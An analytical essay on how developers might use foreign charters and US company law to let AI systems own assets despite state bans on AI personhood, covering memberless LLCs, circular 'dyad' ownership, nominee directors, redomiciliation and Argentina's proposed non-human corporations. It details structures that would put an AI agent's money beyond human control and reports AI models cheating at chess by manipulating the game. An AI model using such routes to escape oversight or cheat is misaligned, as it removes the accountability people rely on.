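# Jurisdictional Arbitrage Against National Limits on AI Asset Ownership

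## What national limits forbid and what a foreign charter could supply

Jurisdictional arbitrage is the practice of choosing the legal system whose rules best suit a purpose. Companies do this when they register where taxes are low, and shipowners do it when they register their ships in countries with light rules. Developers of artificial intelligence may come to do the same, because states differ on whether an AI system, or a company that no human runs, may own property. A limiting state is one that denies that right, while a host jurisdiction is a state or special zone that charters AI-controlled entities that other states would refuse. People disagree about whether hosts will appear, whether other countries would honour what they grant, and whether limiting states, alone or together, could stop them.

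In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued in the *Financial Times* for "non-human corporations", and his government's draft company law includes a category for them. In the United States, by contrast, 77% of registered voters in a poll from the same month wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, and 11% thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood (cited in Brakel, *Should AIs be people too?*, 2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that at least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws against the idea.

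### Owning and controlling

Legal personality is the capacity, granted by law, to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. American statutes call it "personhood". Lawyers divide persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies and associations. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, describes one account in which personality is a cluster of separate legal roles, and the law can grant some and withhold others. A child is a person but cannot make contracts alone. A corporation can make contracts and bring lawsuits but cannot marry. An AI system could therefore have legal personality without a vote or a right to free speech. Brakel calls personality limited to owning, contracting and suing the "thin" version, and the question of asset ownership concerns only that version.

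A jurisdiction creates a company as a legal person by granting it a charter, which in most places takes only a filing and a fee. The company can then own property in its own name and outlast its founders. Because a company can hide the people behind it, banks and tax authorities often ask for its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns it, controls it or profits from it. An AI-controlled entity is a company, foundation or similar legal person whose decisions are in fact made by an AI system, whoever is officially in charge. Such an entity may have no beneficial owner.

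Unless a statute provides otherwise, the law treats software as a thing. In the United States, AI "can manage assets but cannot own them", according to an article on agentic wallets (payment accounts that an AI agent operates) on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings. An agent with the password to an account can move the money, and in that sense controls it, but it has no claim to the money that a court will enforce against everyone else, which is what ownership means. The agent cannot sue a thief who empties the account, and a customer whom the agent defrauds cannot sue it.

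Courts fill the gap by attributing the agent's transactions to the person or company that gave it authority, even where the instruction was as loose as "maximize yield" and nobody foresaw the resulting trade. California removed one defence against this in October 2025 with AB 316. According to EIN Presswire's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, those who develop, alter or use AI can no longer escape liability by asserting that it acted autonomously. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to keep to the default rule of attribution unless a legislature tells them otherwise.

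### A trading agent with $10 million

Suppose a developer in a state that limits AI asset ownership has built a trading agent that has made $10 million. The developer wants to leave the project without a replacement and have the agent keep the money, continue trading and pay for its own servers.

The example does not assume much about what AI can do. According to Mondaq, businesses are already experimenting with systems that pay invoices, rebalance portfolios, execute trades and negotiate commercial terms with little direct human involvement. Performing these functions inside a business that someone else owns requires much less than founding and running a firm unaided, but a trading agent needs only a few of them.

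Property law is the obstacle to an AI agent owning assets. The accounts are in the developer's name, so the developer's creditors can seize them, the tax office will bill the developer for the profits, and the developer's heirs will inherit what is left. A deed of gift to the agent fails because a gift needs a recipient who can hold title. The company registry in the state that limits AI ownership will not register the agent as an owner either, but an island state then offers a charter.

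The island could do this by declaring the agent a legal person. The agent would then own the $10 million in its own name, not through a company. No existing form of business provides this, so the island would have to invent it.

Or the island could charter an entity with no human member or manager. A company or foundation would own the money, and its founding documents would assign every decision to the agent. The entity might also own the code and servers of the agent that runs it. American lawyers have argued for some years that ordinary statutes on limited liability companies (LLCs) already permit something close to this, an LLC that has lost its last member.

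The most conventional arrangement keeps a human director in name. The developer hires someone, perhaps from a firm that supplies directors, to sign whatever the agent proposes. This hardly requires an offshore charter, since company registries everywhere accept human directors and seldom ask how they make decisions. It is also the least secure arrangement for the agent. The developer relies on the director continuing to defer to the agent, but the director keeps the legal power to overrule it, and whoever holds the shares can sell the company or wind it up.

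### The existing limits

Two worries lie behind the laws against AI personhood. One is loss of control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Brakel quotes, warns of corporations without humans that lobby politicians and bring lawsuits. The other is that people could use AI entities to evade blame. Brakel, whose employer (the Future of Life Institute) campaigns against AI personhood, argues that a firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail. Representative Thad Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, gave News From The States much the same reason, saying that courts must hold that the human transgressed, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

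Idaho legislated first, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2026) forbids granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. In 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly instead amended the general definition of "person" that applies throughout the state's code. It passed *House Bill No. 1361*, which excludes the same four things from the term, as an emergency measure.

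Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is the most carefully drafted of these statutes. It forbids any governmental entity, including the courts and the legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban covers the rights and obligations of a human being and those of "a person other than an individual", so a Utah court could not give an AI system the more limited rights of a corporation instead. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

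Tennessee joined them in April 2026. Its law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2.

Bills in other states have moved more slowly. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) is a calendar entry from April 21. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that by June the sponsor was talking about bringing back some of his AI proposals in new versions, so the bill very probably failed. The Regulatory Review listed bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri as pending in June, all of which copy Utah's list of excluded things word for word.

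The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Claggett introduced in September 2025, would go furthest. It would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and bar them from owning or controlling property of any kind, whether land, digital assets, money in an account or intellectual property. It would also void the appointment of an AI system as officer, director or manager of any corporation, partnership or other legal entity. Any assets that an AI system generates or manages would legally belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation".

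The bill has not passed and may never pass. It is in the House Technology and Innovation Committee, which Claggett chairs. After the November 2026 election, he told reporters that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators had until mid-December to act, and any bill not passed by the end of the two-year session lapses.

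Older rules of company law, written without AI in mind, also matter here. Delaware, where many large American companies are chartered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one such director. North Dakota's business code, as reproduced by FindLaw, describes board members of corporations and LLCs as individuals, and the state's general definitions define an individual as a human being. These rules keep an AI system from formally holding a board seat. They do not require the human board member to exercise their own judgement, though a director's general duties might. Each jurisdiction writes these rules for the companies it charters.

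### The European episode

The European Union came closest to the opposite policy. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that asked the European Commission to consider a range of liability schemes. One long-term possibility was a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position in a resolution on civil liability for AI, which stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

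The 2017 proposal was a plan for compensating victims, who could claim against a robot with its own assets or insurance. But legal personality carries rights as well as liability, as Mondaq's article notes. To pay damages from its own funds, a robot must first be able to own them. Novelli and colleagues find that the Union's present rules on data privacy, liability and cybersecurity reinforce each other as obstacles to any extension of personality to AI. These obstacles are still weaker than a ban. Parliamentary resolutions of this kind are not binding, and company law remains largely a matter for the member states.

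### What the bans leave out

Within their own borders, the American statutes are fairly effective at stopping an AI system from claiming property in its own name, even if a foreign jurisdiction has granted it personhood. If the island declared the trading agent a person, a Utah court could not recognise that status, because Utah bans recognising AI personhood as well as granting it. North Dakota's definition of a person would exclude the agent whatever the island had declared. Idaho's looser wording forbids granting personhood "in the state of Idaho", so a lawyer could argue that a court that accepts a status from abroad is not granting it.

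The law treats a foreign company that the agent controls differently from the agent itself, most clearly in North Dakota. Under *Section 1-01-49* of the state's code, "person" excludes artificial intelligence but includes an organization, and "organization" includes a foreign or domestic corporation, limited liability company, trust, "or any legal or commercial entity". Under this wording, the island company is a person in North Dakota, and the definition does not depend on who, or what, makes the company's decisions.

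The other state measures similarly exclude AI without excluding companies. Utah's list of eleven exclusions includes artificial intelligence, plants, weather and any nonhuman "member of a taxonomic domain", but not companies. Idaho's section preserves the status of corporations and other business entities that state law recognised before July 1, 2022. That date leaves some room to argue over kinds of entity that appeared later, but the ban itself does not mention companies. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), as filed, included corporations, firms, companies and associations in its definition of a person and excluded AI in the next clause.

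Legislators drafting these measures had rivers and animals in mind, so they had little reason to write rules about companies. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the Idaho and Utah statutes as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood to animals, nature and sentient machines. Washington's bill fits this pattern. Its sponsor introduced it three months after voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and it lists AI beside atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. North Dakota's legislators did consider companies, in an earlier draft that would have denied personhood to AI and to any new corporation or governmental entity, but the enacted text still lists corporations and governmental entities as persons. A ban that broad would have been unworkable because ordinary commerce depends on companies being able to own things.

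A judge might still decide that a company with no human in it is an AI system under another name and apply the ban to it. But the judge would have to invent a test, because the Idaho, North Dakota and Utah provisions do not define control of a company by software. The argument is harder still if the company has a nominal human director, because the company and its director are then both ordinary persons in law.

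Ohio's attribution clause might not defeat the plan in the example. It would assign the $10 million to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the agent. If that person is the developer, the money remains the developer's after the departure, and the plan fails. But the bill's definition of a person includes any entity with legal personhood under Ohio law, and its definition of an AI system's owner includes any corporation or "other legally recognized entity" that controls or operates one. If Ohio recognises the island company, the company could also qualify, and on the day after the developer leaves, it is the only one still operating the agent. The bill has no rule for choosing between them. If a court chose the company, the clause would attribute the assets of an AI-controlled entity to that same entity.

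The bill lets claimants reach past a corporate structure to a parent or controlling party in some cases, such as when someone deliberately left an AI-related company without enough money to pay for the harm it might cause. A company with $10 million in its account would often count as adequately funded.

A limiting state would therefore need a rule about companies to cover the island company. It could require that an accountable human hold real power over each company that does business there, or refuse to recognise foreign entities that lack such a person. Until it has such a rule, the developer can move the $10 million into the island company's name, give the agent the passwords and have no further role. The charter gives the money a legal owner, but the company still has to find a bank. A bank that asks for the beneficial owner will either record the developer's name or find no one to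 name.

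## The case that competition between jurisdictions will defeat national limits

The developer with the trading agent may not need an island jurisdiction. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that ordinary American statutes already give software "basic legal personhood or at least a very close surrogate of it". Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts most of this and adds that no state can stop it by changing its own law, because companies will register somewhere else. Bayern wants to let people experiment, but LoPucki considers companies without human controllers a threat to human survival. Bayern's argument is a reading of statutes that a court could confirm or reject, while much of LoPucki's is a prediction about how governments will behave.

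### Bayern's company without members

The idea began with Bitcoin. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) observed that a program can hold and spend bitcoins without a bank account in anyone's name. For example, software that ran a network of vending machines could keep the takings and pay people to refill the machines. He suggested that such software needed a suitable legal form, and proposed a memberless entity, which continues to exist without a human or corporate owner.

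Bayern's argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC). American statutes call an LLC's owners its members and leave most of its internal rules to an operating agreement, a private contract that can commit the company to do whatever a computer program determines. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, describes agreements as "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that an enforceable contract can give legal effect to the states of a program. He gives an everyday example in Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021). A colleague was due a pay rise that a computer would apply in bulk, and the rise was legally binding although possibly no human knew the amount.

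In 2017 Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, set out the construction in five steps. For the developer in the example, they would run as follows:

1. The developer files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member. The members manage the company themselves, so it has no separate managers.
2. The developer enters into an operating agreement, possibly with the company itself as the other party.
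3. The agreement provides that the LLC will act as the trading agent determines, within any limits the developer chooses to add.
4. The developer transfers the agent's hardware to the LLC, along with the $10 million.
5. The developer withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The first four steps are fairly ordinary. People often form single-member LLCs, and an owner is free to follow a program's instructions. The dispute is over the fifth step, because LLC statutes generally treat the loss of the last member as a ground for dissolution, in which a company stops trading, pays its debts and closes.

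New York's statute does not require this at once. It mentions a memberless period of 180 days, or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Bayern and colleagues read these words as letting the founder choose how long the company may go without members. If so, the agreement could presumably specify a period that never ends.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, rejected this reading in two blog posts in May 2017. According to LoPucki, Scherer concluded that an LLC can be memberless only briefly, both in New York and under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for states to adopt. LoPucki also calls Bayern's reading of the two statutes "questionable". The sceptics have a good argument from the wording, because a court could hold that a "period" has to end and that the clause exists to give heirs or business partners time to find a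 new member. If founders could extend the memberless period forever, the dissolution rule would apply only to LLCs whose founders had failed to opt out of it.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replied to critics who expect courts to find some way to block the result. Some thought his reading was too far outside legal experience, others that judges would fear a robot takeover, and others that the law exists to promote human rights. He rejected all three objections, but they concern judges' attitudes, whereas Scherer's objection concerns the text of the clause. In the interview with Cambridge University Press two years later, Bayern still held that his techniques "already work today", but granted that in law "everything is subject to dispute".

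A second version of the construction avoids the clause. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that put the AI system in control. A becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder withdraws from both. Neither company is memberless, because each is the other's only member. LoPucki calls the pair a "dyad". The uniform statute defines a member as a person and counts companies as persons. He concludes that a dyad is probably possible under the LLC laws of all or nearly all American jurisdictions.

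Scherer's point about brief periods does not affect the dyad. A judge who wanted to strike down the arrangement would have to hold that two companies owning each other do not count as owners. American courts are not always willing to look past form. Delaware's courts, for example, hold that an action that complies with one section of the corporation statute need not also satisfy another, even where both lead to the same result.

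The dyad is therefore a better legal argument than the memberless LLC, but LoPucki cites no court decision upholding a dyad and no AI system that has operated one. The examples in the comparative study by Bayern and colleagues are also hypothetical: a cloud-storage service that runs itself, and a digital archive whose founder does not trust human trustees to maintain it.

### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

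This construction is harder outside the United States. A German limited company (GmbH) with a single member can lose that member by acquiring its own shares, for instance when the owner dies and leaves them to the company. German lawyers have argued since 1915 about what happens next. Some hold that any act with this result is void, and others that the company can last indefinitely. The prevailing opinion is that it survives only for a transitional period before dissolution.

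The main objection to a permanently memberless GmbH is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that an AI system could make them. But the GmbH statute requires every director to be a natural person. Some lawyers consider that rule unconstitutional, though Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a similar provision in January 2016.

Swiss law is stricter about membership. A Swiss stock corporation or LLC must have at least one shareholder or member, and it cannot meet this requirement by owning all its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary. Its directors or managing officers must be human, and they cannot delegate some of their duties. A director could let an AI system run the business, and the system's actions would still bind the company. But the director might be personally liable for those actions, and so would probably want a shareholder to promise compensation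 for any loss.

A Swiss foundation, which is a fund dedicated to a purpose, looks more promising because it never has members. But it needs a board of human trustees, at least three in the government's view, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Its purpose must also benefit someone. A foundation that existed only to keep an AI system running might fail that test, while one that used the system to provide a public service would probably pass.

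In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) has no board. It needs two members, and both may be companies. Bayern and colleagues propose that two corporate members agree to treat an AI system's acts as the acts of the partnership, and they see nothing in principle to prevent this. The corporate members still have to approve the accounts, and if they are British companies, each needs a human director. Companies from a more permissive jurisdiction might not, so whether a British LLP's members need human directors would depend on foreign company law.

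The study also considers a more radical version, in which both members of the LLP withdraw at the same time. British law makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP carry on for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would remain. No rule closes the partnership automatically, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar might eventually strike it off because it could not file valid accounts. The study calls this version unlikely to be stable, and its authors knew of no litigation on either version.

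Burri, in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that most of these techniques make creative use of rules intended for transitional phases in a company's life. New York's 180-day rule has the same weakness. A judge who considers the purpose of such a rule could easily conclude that it was never meant to support a permanent business. The dyad and the LLP with two corporate members avoid this problem because neither relies on a gap in membership.

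### LoPucki's four features of company law

LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as one in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation and no human can still modify the algorithm. This is the extreme case of an AI-controlled entity. He lists four features of company law that leave people exposed to it:

- Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most forms of entity in most countries.
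- Entities can change the law that governs them quickly and easily.
- Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the entities they charter.
- Charter competition, the rivalry between jurisdictions to attract company registrations by offering more permissive law, makes it virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control.

The first two are legal claims. The third was a factual claim about the state of company registries when he wrote, and the fourth is a prediction.

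To support the first claim, LoPucki ran a small experiment in Delaware. Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but it allows the founding certificate to provide for management without a board. In 2016 he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it. Delaware issued the charter, accepted an annual tax report that named no director, and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017.

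The experiment shows that Delaware's registry will accept a corporation without a human director. LoPucki set up the corporation himself, so the experiment does not show that a court would uphold one with no human behind it.

He also surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States and considered the entity type in each that would be most hospitable to an AI system. The table lists his findings in his order, from most to least receptive. They describe the law as of about 2017, before Britain left the European Union.

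| Jurisdiction and entity | Ban on circular ownership | Human required | Can it move to or from foreign company law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None | Yes, by asset sale, merger or conversion |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE free zone) offshore company | Weak | None | Only by selling its assets |
| United Kingdom company | Yes | One director | Yes, but mergers only with European and treaty countries |
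| Chinese LLC | No | One director and one supervisor | No |
| German GmbH | No | One director | Yes, but mergers and conversions only with European and treaty countries |
| Japanese LLC | No | One representative | No |
| Indian limited liability partnership | No | Two designated partners | Yes, in two steps |
| Swiss LLC | Yes | One managing director | Yes, though it can convert only outwards |

None of the eight allows an entity without members, but all of them allow one company to be a member of another. A founder could therefore arrange companies in a ring, each a member of the next, even across several countries. Six of the eight require a human somewhere in the structure. LoPucki thinks this matters little except in Switzerland and China, because elsewhere the human appears to be an agent whom the owners can instruct. In India, for example, the statute makes designated partners responsible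 for filing documents and liable for penalties, but gives them no power to decide what the partnership does.

### Hiring a human instead

Such an agent is easy to hire. LoPucki describes a large industry of nominee directors, who sign what a client tells them to sign. Under a typical contract, an "authorized person" sends the director instructions, and the director agrees to resign on request. He cites newspaper research that found two people who had each held more than 4,000 directorships. The law requires directors to act in the company's interests, but he finds that nominees commonly follow orders anyway.

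For most purposes this is simpler than a ring of LLCs. In a passage that LoPucki quotes, Bayern made the same point to defend memberless companies, arguing that an AI system can already do most of what such a company would allow with "a single willing collaborator", so permitting the company adds little risk. LoPucki disagrees because a human collaborator may refuse to go beyond a certain point, and the state can threaten that person with prison. A company without a human collaborator has no such limits. It can also copy itself quickly and cheaply, since forming another company takes as little as an hour in some places and costs about $70 in others.

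Many developers can get what they want at home by hiring a human, which weakens the prediction that they will move to foreign hosts in large numbers. But this does little to help states that limit AI ownership, because a nominee satisfies any rule that requires only that a human be named as director. The nominee can overrule the AI system, but circular ownership would reduce that risk. If the shares belong to a ring of companies that the trading agent controls, only the agent can dismiss the director, and no human shareholder can sell or close the company. The director could still disobey before being dismissed, or tell the authorities.

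LoPucki predicts that people will want to give up control completely once the technology is good enough, and he suggests several motives, among them terrorism, philanthropy, curiosity and the wish to escape liability. The Swiss lawyer Daniel Häusermann examined Bayern's proposal under Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*. In a passage that LoPucki quotes, Häusermann expects more demand for AI-run entities that make profits for people or serve charities than for entities with no human beneficiaries. His forecast seems more plausible for ordinary businesses, since most founders want the money, so entities with no human beneficiary may be rare even if they are legal.

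### Moving a company between legal systems

Redomiciliation moves an existing entity from one jurisdiction's company law to another's without dissolving it. It is central to LoPucki's argument because the place of registration decides who may form an entity, what they must disclose and whether a human has to take part. If the state that chartered the developer's company began to require a human manager, the trading agent could redomicile the company to a state that did not, without having to move its servers or bank account.

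The simplest method is a conversion, in which a company files papers in the new jurisdiction and comes under its law. Delaware treats a foreign corporation that converts this way as the same entity and does not require it to wind up its affairs. A company can achieve much the same outcome by merging into a new company abroad, or by selling its assets to one and then dissolving. LoPucki notes that a sale may leave no public record. Of the eight jurisdictions he surveyed, only China and Japan allowed no method.

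Delaware and Nevada have unusual laws that let a company from outside the United States become a company of that state while continuing to exist under its original law. It then has two legal homes and can renounce either one. An AI-controlled entity with this status would already have a second legal home if the first adopted hostile laws.

An AI system could also set up copies of its company in advance. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban AI-controlled entities. If a system had a company in each, on average one would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Legislators copy one another, as those who borrowed Utah's list did, so the decisions probably would not be independent, and the chance would be lower. But a real developer could choose from far more than ten jurisdictions, including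 some much less likely to pass a ban.

Changing a company's governing law does not protect assets that remain within reach of a hostile government. LoPucki accepts that a state can seize local assets and set conditions on doing business within its borders. But he argues that states generally do not use these powers against the internal arrangements of foreign companies. They ask such companies to register, name a local agent and pay a fee, and otherwise let the law of the place that chartered them govern.

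### Why LoPucki expects reform to fail

Bayern wrote that if legislatures dislike memberless companies, they "can easily amend the LLC acts to prevent it". LoPucki disagrees for two reasons. Legislatures are reluctant to make their companies less attractive to buyers, partly because some legislatures depend on the fees. And if one did act, it would change little, because most founders would buy the company they wanted from another government. He concludes that rules against AI-controlled entities could not work until nearly all jurisdictions had adopted them.

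Reform would also have to cover more than LLC statutes. LoPucki lists direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of entities, disclosure of every entity's beneficial owners, and a system for tracing money across borders in real time. Disclosure would force an AI-controlled entity to admit that it has no human controller or lie about having one, but in his experience governments promise disclosure and then fail to deliver it. He cites a study in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

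Events since 2018 give LoPucki's pessimism mixed support. He reported an estimate that a bill requiring American companies to disclose their owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress nevertheless enacted the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from its reporting requirement. LoPucki acknowledged that European Union countries had already begun to require disclosure.

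The state laws against AI personhood are weaker evidence either way. The four that have passed show that legislatures will restrict AI when that is popular, but they do not regulate who or what controls a company, so no state risked losing company registrations by passing one. That omission fits LoPucki's theory, but it could equally be that legislators had not thought about companies run by software.

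His own survey also suggests that charter competition is slower than he implies. He expects it to eliminate meaningful regulation, yet six of the eight jurisdictions he examined still required a human somewhere, and two of them did not let companies leave. Decades of competition had not removed the requirement for a human, though it may be easy to satisfy.

LoPucki can answer that one permissive jurisdiction is enough, and the Cayman Islands LLC in his survey needed no human. That answer depends on other countries continuing to accept such companies as valid. Burri thought it unclear how far they would tolerate novel uses of foreign business forms, because mutual recognition seems to assume that a country is familiar with the form and what people use it for.

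## The case for hosting AI-run companies

Argentina's government hopes to win the charter competition that LoPucki fears. Milei and his minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, published their *Financial Times* article in early June 2026, days after the government sent its company law bill to Congress. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports that the article invited AI "to break free". Other writers defend AI-run companies because they expect such companies to make AI more accountable or less dangerous, and most of these writers would impose stricter conditions than Milei.

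### Limited liability since 1602

Milei and Sturzenegger take the Dutch East India Company, founded in March 1602, as their model. Its investors had limited liability, meaning they could lose only what they had put in. According to El Cronista's *Milei propone en el Financial Times crear la “corporación no humana”*, they argue that capital began to move on a large scale only after the law limited risk in this way, and that the industrial revolution owed its completion to Dutch company law. World output has since grown more than 200-fold, with population and income per head each up about fifteenfold.

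Milei and Sturzenegger acknowledge that as late as 1824, critics of limited liability complained that it let rich men risk part of their surplus and keep the rest of their fortune if the venture failed, leaving others with the losses. Milei sees the critics' mistake repeated in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, an American ruling from 2023. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, runs its rules and votes as software on a blockchain. The court treated one as a general partnership, which exposed its members to personal liability for its debts. Milei and Sturzenegger conclude that companies run by AI agents could not exist without limited liability, because the agents exercise independent judgement in unpredictable surroundings.

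The analogy supports only part of the proposal. Limited liability protects a company's owners, while the company remains liable up to the full value of its assets. The bZx case involved human members to protect, but a company with no shareholders has none. It needs the law to let it own property. Investors who want to limit their losses on an AI venture can already form an ordinary company.

The protection could still matter to whoever launches the agent. Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley repeats an investor's story about the world's largest asset manager, which supposedly has an AI adviser that is 99.9% accurate but won't use it in the United States for fear of lawsuits over the other 0.1%. If a separate company with little money owned the adviser, the manager could cap its losses and clients would bear the rest, which is the transfer of risk that the critics of 1824 disliked.

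Milei also promises a low corporate tax rate, a free choice of corporate governance law and no regulation of AI. According to elDiarioAR's *Milei pidió que las big tech se instalen en Argentina*, the only restriction in the article is that companies must declare their final beneficiaries, to prevent money laundering. This requirement fits badly with the rest of the plan, because a company that needs no human shareholders may have no beneficiary to declare.

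Sturzenegger has been open about the competition. In April he suggested that Argentina could host 50 million autonomous agents that would produce for the whole world and pay taxes in Argentina, according to Infobae's *Javier Milei defendió en el Financial Times el desarrollo de la IA* (2026). In osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies*, he hopes that Europe will keep its current rules and predicts that Argentina will be the first country to change such rules. LoPucki expected governments to reason this way, but the minister's hopes are not evidence that the companies will come.

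### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

Harari replied in the *Financial Times* on June 8. He granted that AI companies might create a great deal of wealth, but called legal personhood "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems. A company without humans could also hire workers and donate to election campaigns.

Harari's main argument, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises it, is that a human chief executive fears both bankruptcy for the company and prison for himself, while an AI executive has only bankruptcy to fear. Harari expects such an executive to be good at finding loopholes and willing to try anything when its company is about to fail. As evidence, he cites an experiment by Palisade Research, a Berkeley non-profit, which had AI models play chess against a powerful chess program. According to the translation of his article in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*,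 models that were almost certain to lose repeatedly cheated by manipulating the game environment.

Milei answered on June 18 with an official statement, Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). Its central point is that registration brings an AI system under the law, because the law can dissolve a registered company, attach its assets or hold it liable. Such a company also has a net worth and a single name to which the law can tie its dealings, so anyone it cheats has something to claim against. If AI firms are riskier than human ones, Milei argues, identifying the assets behind them matters more.

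Milei also denies that loopholes are a special problem, since humans exploit them too and nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. He sees a contradiction in Harari's worry that an AI system cannot be punished, because Harari also says it would treat bankruptcy as death. "So, do AIs worry or not about punishment?" Milei asks. If they do, he thinks they have more to lose than a human executive and will probably be more cautious.

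Press reports made the argument stronger than it was in the official statement. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* adds that authorities would have clear powers to monitor AI-run companies, but the statement does not mention monitoring. Registration gives an authority a company's name and address. To monitor the company's decisions, the authority would also need the power to inspect its software, and staff who understood that software.

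### Which sanctions work without a human

Suppose the trading agent's island company defrauds a customer of $2 million. The customer sues, wins and collects from the $10 million in the company's account. Milei is right that the customer doesn't need a human defendant, provided the money is still there and a court can reach it. But if the loss is $30 million, the customer can recover at most a third of it.

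A court can dissolve the company, but this is of limited use because it does not stop the agent, which is a program on a server and may control several other companies. LoPucki points out that the agent could also replace the dissolved company quickly and cheaply. Stopping the agent requires an order against whoever hosts the servers, and a court could make that order whether or not the agent had a company.

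Fines can deter an agent built to make money, but only up to a point. Suppose a company has $10 million, and the authorities catch one fraud in ten. If they catch the company, it loses the proceeds and everything else it owns. Its expected loss of its own money is $1 million, so any fraud that brings in more than about $1.1 million is profitable on average. Raising the fine changes nothing, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. A human director would also risk prison, however much money the company had.

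This also resolves the contradiction Milei found. An agent can fear the end of its company without fearing prison. While the company is healthy, that fear gives the agent a reason to obey the law, as Milei says. Once honest trading is certain to end in bankruptcy, the agent loses nothing more by breaking the law, and a successful fraud might save the company. Palisade's models cheated in a comparable position at chess, although that tells us little about how an agent would run a business over several years. The threat of dissolution would not influence an agent whose developers gave it no interest in the company's survival.

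Milei compares a registered company with "no protection at all", but customers usually have some protection without one. Under the default rule of attribution, a defrauded customer can already sue the developer, whose liability may be unlimited. If the developer puts the agent into a company with limited liability and leaves, the customer may no longer be able to sue the developer.

The inclusion argument is much stronger for an agent with no traceable human behind it. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, borrows two examples from Google DeepMind researchers: an "escaped AI" that acts beyond its owner's control and an "orphan AI" whose owner has disappeared. A registered company with assets would help the victims of such agents. But the agents would have to register voluntarily, and one that makes its money through fraud has little reason to. The agents most likely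 to register are those that want bank accounts and enforceable contracts.

### Proposals that put a human back

The Argentine bill draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic. Florencia Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, a report for the news agency EFE, lists safeguards in his proposal that the bill does not specify:

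- supervisory bodies
- insurance
- a human committee that is jointly liable
- a switch to turn the system off if something goes wrong

These safeguards address most of the weaknesses in Milei's version. Insurance could pay a victim whose losses exceed the company's assets, and the insurer has a financial reason to check how the agent behaves. Joint liability lets a claimant demand the whole debt from any committee member, so someone's personal savings are again at risk. The switch stops the software itself, which would keep running after the company was dissolved. Supervisory bodies could provide the monitoring that registration alone does not.

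They would also make the company less attractive to the developer in the example, who wants to leave without a replacement. People who are liable for everything the agent does will want the power to stop it and payment for the risk. A company on Kargieman's terms would probably satisfy many of those who want an accountable human, but it would do less to distinguish Argentina from other places to register.

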